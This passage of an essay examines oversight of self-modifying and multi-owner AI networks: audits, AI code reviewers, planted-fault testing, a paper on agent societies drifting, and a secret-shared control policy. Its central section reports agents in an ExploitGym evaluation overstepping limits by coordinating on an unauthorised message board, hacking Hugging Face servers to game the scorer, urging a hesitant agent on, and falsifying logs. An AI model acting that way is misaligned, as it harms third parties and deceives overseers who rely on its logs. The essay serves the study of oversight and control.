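Passing an audit is limited evidence of safety, because a team could understand a dangerous change as well as a safe one. In one of the paper's invented examples, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure and still passes because it understands exactly what it has put off. The audits also don't require people to explain the model's behaviour, so a fault hidden in the weights could get through even if everyone answered perfectly.

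When a system modifies itself, there may also be nobody to question about a change. No person approved individual edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop. An operator could solve this by naming someone who must be able to explain every change to the improvement procedure before it takes effect. That person could not explain thousands of changes a day, so the rule would slow the system down, and speed is arguably the system's main benefit. Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits for leading AI companies and say the audits do not address people who run self-improving systems on openly available models.

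### Letting AI do the reviewing

The remaining option is to have AI read the changes that people cannot. Anthropic already uses an automated Claude reviewer to check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it joins the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

That result is better than it sounds, because some very good engineers had missed these bugs. But the reviewer still missed two thirds of them, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms it would have raised. The bugs were also accidental, and a reviewer that finds accidental mistakes may do worse against a change that a person or system has made to look harmless.

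AI can also do research on oversight itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the agents on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent, closing 23 percent of the gap would mean reaching 64.6 percent, and closing 97 percent would mean reaching 79.4 percent.

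Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the real gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The comparison is uneven because the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A high score can hide this kind of limitation, so someone has to look for it.

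Agreement between similar AI models is weak evidence that they are right, whether they are judging single answers or reviewing code changes. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, a Claude reviewer reads it, and a Claude judge decides whether coding sessions succeeded. Suppose 100 changes contain a fault and a reviewer catches a third of them, leaving 67. A second reviewer that made unrelated mistakes would leave about 44, but a second copy of the same reviewer might miss the same faults and leave all 67.

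If another layer of AI checks the reviewers, that layer needs checking too. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about improvement, where a system that improves the improver also needs improving. At some point people have to test a reviewer directly.

They can do this without reading everything the reviewer reads. For example, Bodkin and colleagues discuss directing an AI system to sabotage the research to see whether the oversight catches it. If a reviewer catches all of 300 planted faults, people can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of faults of that kind. The work then grows with the number of reviewer versions, which a company controls, instead of the number of changes. However, the reviewer must stay fixed between tests, and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

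People can also sample what the reviewer does not show them. Of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, Anthropic's staff see about 50, the ones the system ranks highest. Reading a random 300 of the rest would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each. If 1 percent of the unseen transcripts contained something serious, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

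AI reviewers create work for people as well as saving it. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in software around the world within weeks, and that the difficulty now is fixing them fast enough. A self-modifying system with a good reviewer could face the same backlog. It would then keep building on known faults unless it paused the kind of change the reviewer had flagged until someone dealt with the findings.

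## What changes when the system has many machines and owners?

A company that runs a self-modifying system can give auditors the current version, name the person who approves each change, and switch the system off. In the open network that Goertzel proposes, nobody could do these things alone. If 1,000 owners each run a copy that edits itself between jobs, there may soon be 1,000 versions, and auditors who check one would learn little about the other 999. The owners could agree to install only approved versions, but the constraint would depend on every owner keeping to the agreement.

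Stopping the system is harder too. Suppose auditors find a dangerous fault and ask all 1,000 owners to shut down. If 950 comply, 50 machines still run the faulty version. If the number of copies then doubles every day, there will be 1,600 after five days. Goertzel's objection to a verified pause, that governments cannot monitor AI scattered across ordinary machines, therefore also applies to his own network.

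### What many owners may add

A network with many owners may be harder to capture. Suppose nine organisations run it, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being taken over by someone who wants to remove a constraint. If one organisation decided for everyone, the constraint would have a 20 percent chance of being removed. If removing it required five of the nine to agree, the chance would fall to about 2 percent.

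This works only for decisions that need a majority. If each organisation can remove the constraint from its own copy, the chance that at least one copy loses it is 87 percent. The figures also depend on the nine organisations failing independently. If they all run the same model and one trick fools it, the chance of losing the constraint returns to 20 percent, even with a majority rule.

Real diversity among model suppliers can be useful in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, the safeguards of some American models blocked its security team because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The Stack reports that the team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. If every supplier had used the same safeguards, the team would have had no other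 model to switch to.

Copies on different machines could also check each other's edits and report violations. The attack gives some evidence of how well AI agents do this.

### The Hugging Face attack

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by three outside investigators, describes what happened next.

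The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave notes in an internal service that other agents also used, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

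The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but teach the group something. The agents also developed conventions for claiming and pausing work, but they still got in each other's way.

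About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation by an agent that had inferred the company might host the benchmark's solutions (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues agree about the cheating but think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to work out the hidden codes, but held back because they expected the scorer to check their logs and reject a code obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check,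 so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

This finding about motive rests on the agents' written reasoning and messages, much of which the investigators had to analyse with AI. The investigators also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

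### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem several weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
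| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the internal service had an intruder with administrator access | They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
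| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The victim ended the attack, and OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until nine days after it began. The June alert is the most worrying entry in the table. Responders had identified the test and the message board and could have stopped the run, but the monitor was of little use because they did not recognise what its warning meant.

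Having one owner made it easier to respond. OpenAI could stop the evaluation everywhere, preserve the records and lock away the model's weights. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July it shut down another saved version it had since identified. If a company can take more than a week to find all its own copies, a network of independent owners will probably take much longer.

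### What the attack shows about distributed agents

OpenAI owned all the machines, and about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a single research model, so we cannot infer from the attack how a network of different models with different owners would behave. The attack does show that many copies of a model do not automatically check one another, because the agents on the board would almost certainly have approved it if they had voted at its height.

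The agents often recognised that what they were doing was wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join, but this did not stop the others. In a network, an agent that objects would need a way to reach someone who can stop the activity.

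Auditors would also have learned little about this behaviour from testing one agent alone, because the agents shared discoveries and took risks for the group that would have made no sense for a lone agent. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. An audit of a network therefore has to test many copies together, preferably with some tasks that they cannot solve.

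The logs were not completely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 agents, about 7 percent of those they studied, that had made the logs show one command when they had run another. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A network that relies on each machine's own logs would give its agents more chances to falsify them.

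The agents did not rewrite themselves during the attack, so self-modification did not cause it, but training may have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and suspects that the model had generalised from exercises in which agents were allowed to work together. An open network would let its agents communicate from the start, so it could not rely on isolation to prevent such coordination.

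In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Can a society of agents stay safe on its own?

Some researchers think that agents left to improve one another will become less safe even if they start out well behaved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents cannot continuously improve itself, stay completely isolated from people and remain safe at the same time.

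They represent human standards by $\pi^*$, an ideal distribution over everything the agents might write, and the state of all the agents after round $t$ by $\Theta_t$. In an isolated society, each new state depends only on the one before it, so nothing further arrives from outside about what people want. A standard result in information theory then gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

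where $I$ measures how much the agents' state reveals about human standards. The agents can keep this information or lose it, but they cannot gain more.

The inequality does not prove that they must lose it, so Wang and colleagues need a second argument, which concerns rare behaviour. The agents learn from a limited number of samples of their own output, which may include no example of a rare safe behaviour. Suppose one output in 10,000 shows an agent refusing a certain rare request. There is a 61 percent chance that 5,000 samples will contain no such refusal, in which case the next round of training would have no example to reinforce it.

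Wang and colleagues then assume that a behaviour becomes less likely on average when nothing similar appears in the training data. This assumption is plausible, but it applies only once some safe behaviour has become rare. Their formal conclusion is therefore that isolated self-improvement "typically" makes a society less safe, which is weaker than the impossibility they claim.

Whether an isolated society of agents can keep its constraints also depends on what counts as isolation. At the start, designers could add a rule that blocks certain actions and that the agents cannot edit. The rule would give the agents no new information about human standards, but it could still hold indefinitely. Wang and colleagues list fixed rules among their remedies and count them as outside help. If the rule counts as part of the society instead, an isolated society can keep at least some constraints.

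In their experiments, agents built on Qwen3-8B improved themselves for 20 rounds. In one version, one agent wrote questions and another trained on them. In the other, the agents talked to each other and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers tested the agents with an automated attack using 50 harmful requests and with 817 questions about common misconceptions. In the training version, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the memory version, resistance to attack declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

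These results agree with the declines that Shao and colleagues measured in self-trained models. But a starting score of 3.6 means the agents were already giving harmful answers under attack, so the experiment did not begin with a safe society. Wang and colleagues also did not compare the isolated agents with a group that received outside correction, which would directly test whether isolation caused the decline.

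The paper's examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are weaker evidence. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrine for it. In another, agents agreed with a post urging AI systems to break free of human control. Wang and colleagues selected these conversations, and the behavior in them may reflect play-acting as much as a loss of safety. Moltbook also isn't a closed system, since they attribute at least one of the extreme posts to a user. In another conversation that they count as a failure, an agent published a secret access key, and others warned against using it and recommended replacing it. That looks more like agents checking each other successfully.

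An open network whose users rate its agents would not be isolated in this sense. The argument therefore supports human rating if the ratings contain information about the constraint, but ratings of everyday work often lack it. Wang and colleagues also suggest having people review a sample of what the agents learn from, adding outside data, and restoring an earlier version when the agents drift too far. A rollback is simple for one owner, but in a network thousands of owners would need to do it.

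### Who is responsible for a network's actions?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there was a company to notify and blame. In a network, responsibility can be divided among so many people that nobody accepts it. Suppose a firm's copy of the system writes an edit that makes customer data easier to leak. Users on other machines rate the new version's answers highly, so it spreads, and a copy at a university then leaks a customer list. The firm did not choose to install the edit at the university, the university did not write it, and the users only rated answers.

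One option is to hold each machine's owner responsible for what runs on it. Goertzel gives a reason for this when he argues, against OpenAI, that whoever deploys a system, rather than whoever trained it, decides what it is used for. The rule would give owners a reason to refuse doubtful versions. But a volunteer with one computer cannot check 20 modifications a day and may be unable to pay for serious damage. Careful volunteers might leave, and the remaining owners would be those least worried about causing harm.

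Another answer is to require a named person or organisation to approve each release. This makes investigation easier, because someone has to explain why the release seemed safe, but it brings back some of the central control that the network was supposed to avoid. A fund paid for by all the owners could compensate victims when nobody can trace the fault. It would do less to prevent harm, since a careless owner would pay only a small part of the cost.

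Investigators would also need the owners' records. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a full copy of the message board, all from one company. If those agents had run on machines belonging to 1,000 owners, the investigators would have needed 1,000 sets of logs. A network could require members to share logs after an incident, but an owner with something to hide could leave.

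### The fork problem

An owner who leaves can take a copy of the system (a fork). In most open-source projects this is a valuable protection, because users who dislike the leadership can continue the project without those leaders. If one group took control of the main network, a fork might be the only version that kept the original constraint.

But a fork can also drop the constraint. Its new owner can delete the code that blocks network access, ignore the ratings and refuse audits. Earlier audits describe the version the owner copied, so they become less relevant with every change the fork makes. Even an owner with no bad intentions might remove a slow safety check to save money and never find out what it prevented.

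The main network could refuse to exchange data or services with forks that cannot show they run an approved version. This would deter owners who need the network, but it would have little effect on owners whose forks work well alone.

Goertzel is normally happy for people to copy his work, but he makes an exception for a system approaching superintelligence. He worries that somebody could copy part of the network, train out its beneficial goals and put in their own.

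### Splitting up the control policy

Goertzel's answer is to make sure that the most dangerous abilities do not fit into any part that somebody can steal. If $\theta$ is the level of ability at which a detached copy could cause a catastrophe, he wants

$$\text{best possible fork} < \theta < \text{whole network}$$

for an attacker with a given budget and amount of time.

He would protect the policy for inference control, which chooses the next step of reasoning. In his Hyperon design, the possible steps are logical rules that anyone can read, but there are far too many to try them all, so the system learns from experience which are worth taking. He expects a policy learned across biology, finance and many other fields to be much better than one learned in any single field, so a fork with only part of that policy would be less capable.

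The network would divide the policy into secret shares to stop anyone copying the whole of it. For example, suppose the secret is the number 7, and three people each receive one point on the line $y = 7 + 3x$: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret where $x = 0$, but one person can't, because a line through a single point could have any value there. Real schemes use a form of arithmetic in which too few shares reveal nothing about the secret, and they can require any chosen number of people.

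The machines would use secure multiparty computation, a method by which several machines calculate a result from their shares without ever recombining them or seeing one another's. The result would be a single instruction, such as to request a fact from another machine, combine two conclusions or refuse the task. Because this method is slow and takes a lot of computing power, most reasoning would run without it.

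The group of machines needed would depend on the task. A narrow, low-risk question might need no group, while one involving biology, chemistry and security might need enough reputable machines from each field, along with independent validators and a governance vote.

This arrangement would give owners a way to stop the network from using the protected policy, which they otherwise lack. If there are 100 shares and any 60 are enough to use the policy, 41 owners can block it by refusing to take part. But 60 dishonest owners could use it as they liked, and a fault that took 41 machines offline would disable it for everybody. Refusing would block only the protected policy, so ordinary reasoning on each machine would continue.

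Goertzel describes several weaknesses himself:

- An attacker can watch the network's answers for a long time and train an imitation of the policy, which he considers the main remaining attack.
- An authorised group can ask for something harmful.
- Someone can create false members to fill the group.
- A single debugging log that records the policy in readable form can give it away.
- The protection is weak at first, when the network has little shared experience to protect.

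Goertzel is still working out the mathematics, and his essay reports no test of the design. The design protects a policy that covers many fields. Such a policy may be essential for general superintelligence, but Goertzel has conceded that a breakaway group might need an edge in only one field, such as engineered biology. A fork that keeps the public code and relearns how to reason about biology might be dangerous even without the rest of the policy.

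### Can outsiders audit a hidden policy?

Goertzel's case for an open network depends on people being able to inspect its reasoning, and secret sharing would hide the policy that directs that reasoning. Readers could still check each logical step, but they could not see why the system chose it. If the policy always searched one drug company's studies first and stopped as soon as it had an answer, the advice would favour that company even if every step were valid.

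Auditors could test the policy by asking it many questions, but an attacker would train an imitation the same way. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers, auditors need about 30,000 answers. Goertzel proposes to limit how many questions anyone can ask and how much each answer reveals. These limits would slow auditors as well as attackers, unless the network gave auditors special access. The network would then have to choose trusted auditors, and everyone else would have to rely on them.

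He also wants the policy to keep changing, so that an imitation soon falls behind. These changes would also make audit findings go out of date. The network could publish old tests once it had stopped using them, but not old policies, because an old policy might still be good enough for a dangerous fork.

The design includes a layer for governance and auditing, with human review, records of which groups approved what, and cryptographic proofs that reveal one fact about the policy without revealing the rest. Such a proof might show that every change had the required approvals, but it could show that the policy is fair or safe only if somebody had first defined those properties precisely enough to prove them.

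The network could reduce the conflict by hiding less. Goertzel would put the rules for refusing dangerous tasks inside the hidden policy, but outsiders need to check these rules most. A separate public program could apply them instead, checking every instruction from the hidden policy before any machine carried it out. Since the policy can give only a few kinds of instruction, the program could be short enough for people to read. Attackers could also read it to find dangerous requests that it fails to recognise, and it would not detect a policy that favoured one drug company. It could still enforce a simple limit, such as a ban on sending private data to another machine, on every owner who agreed to run it.
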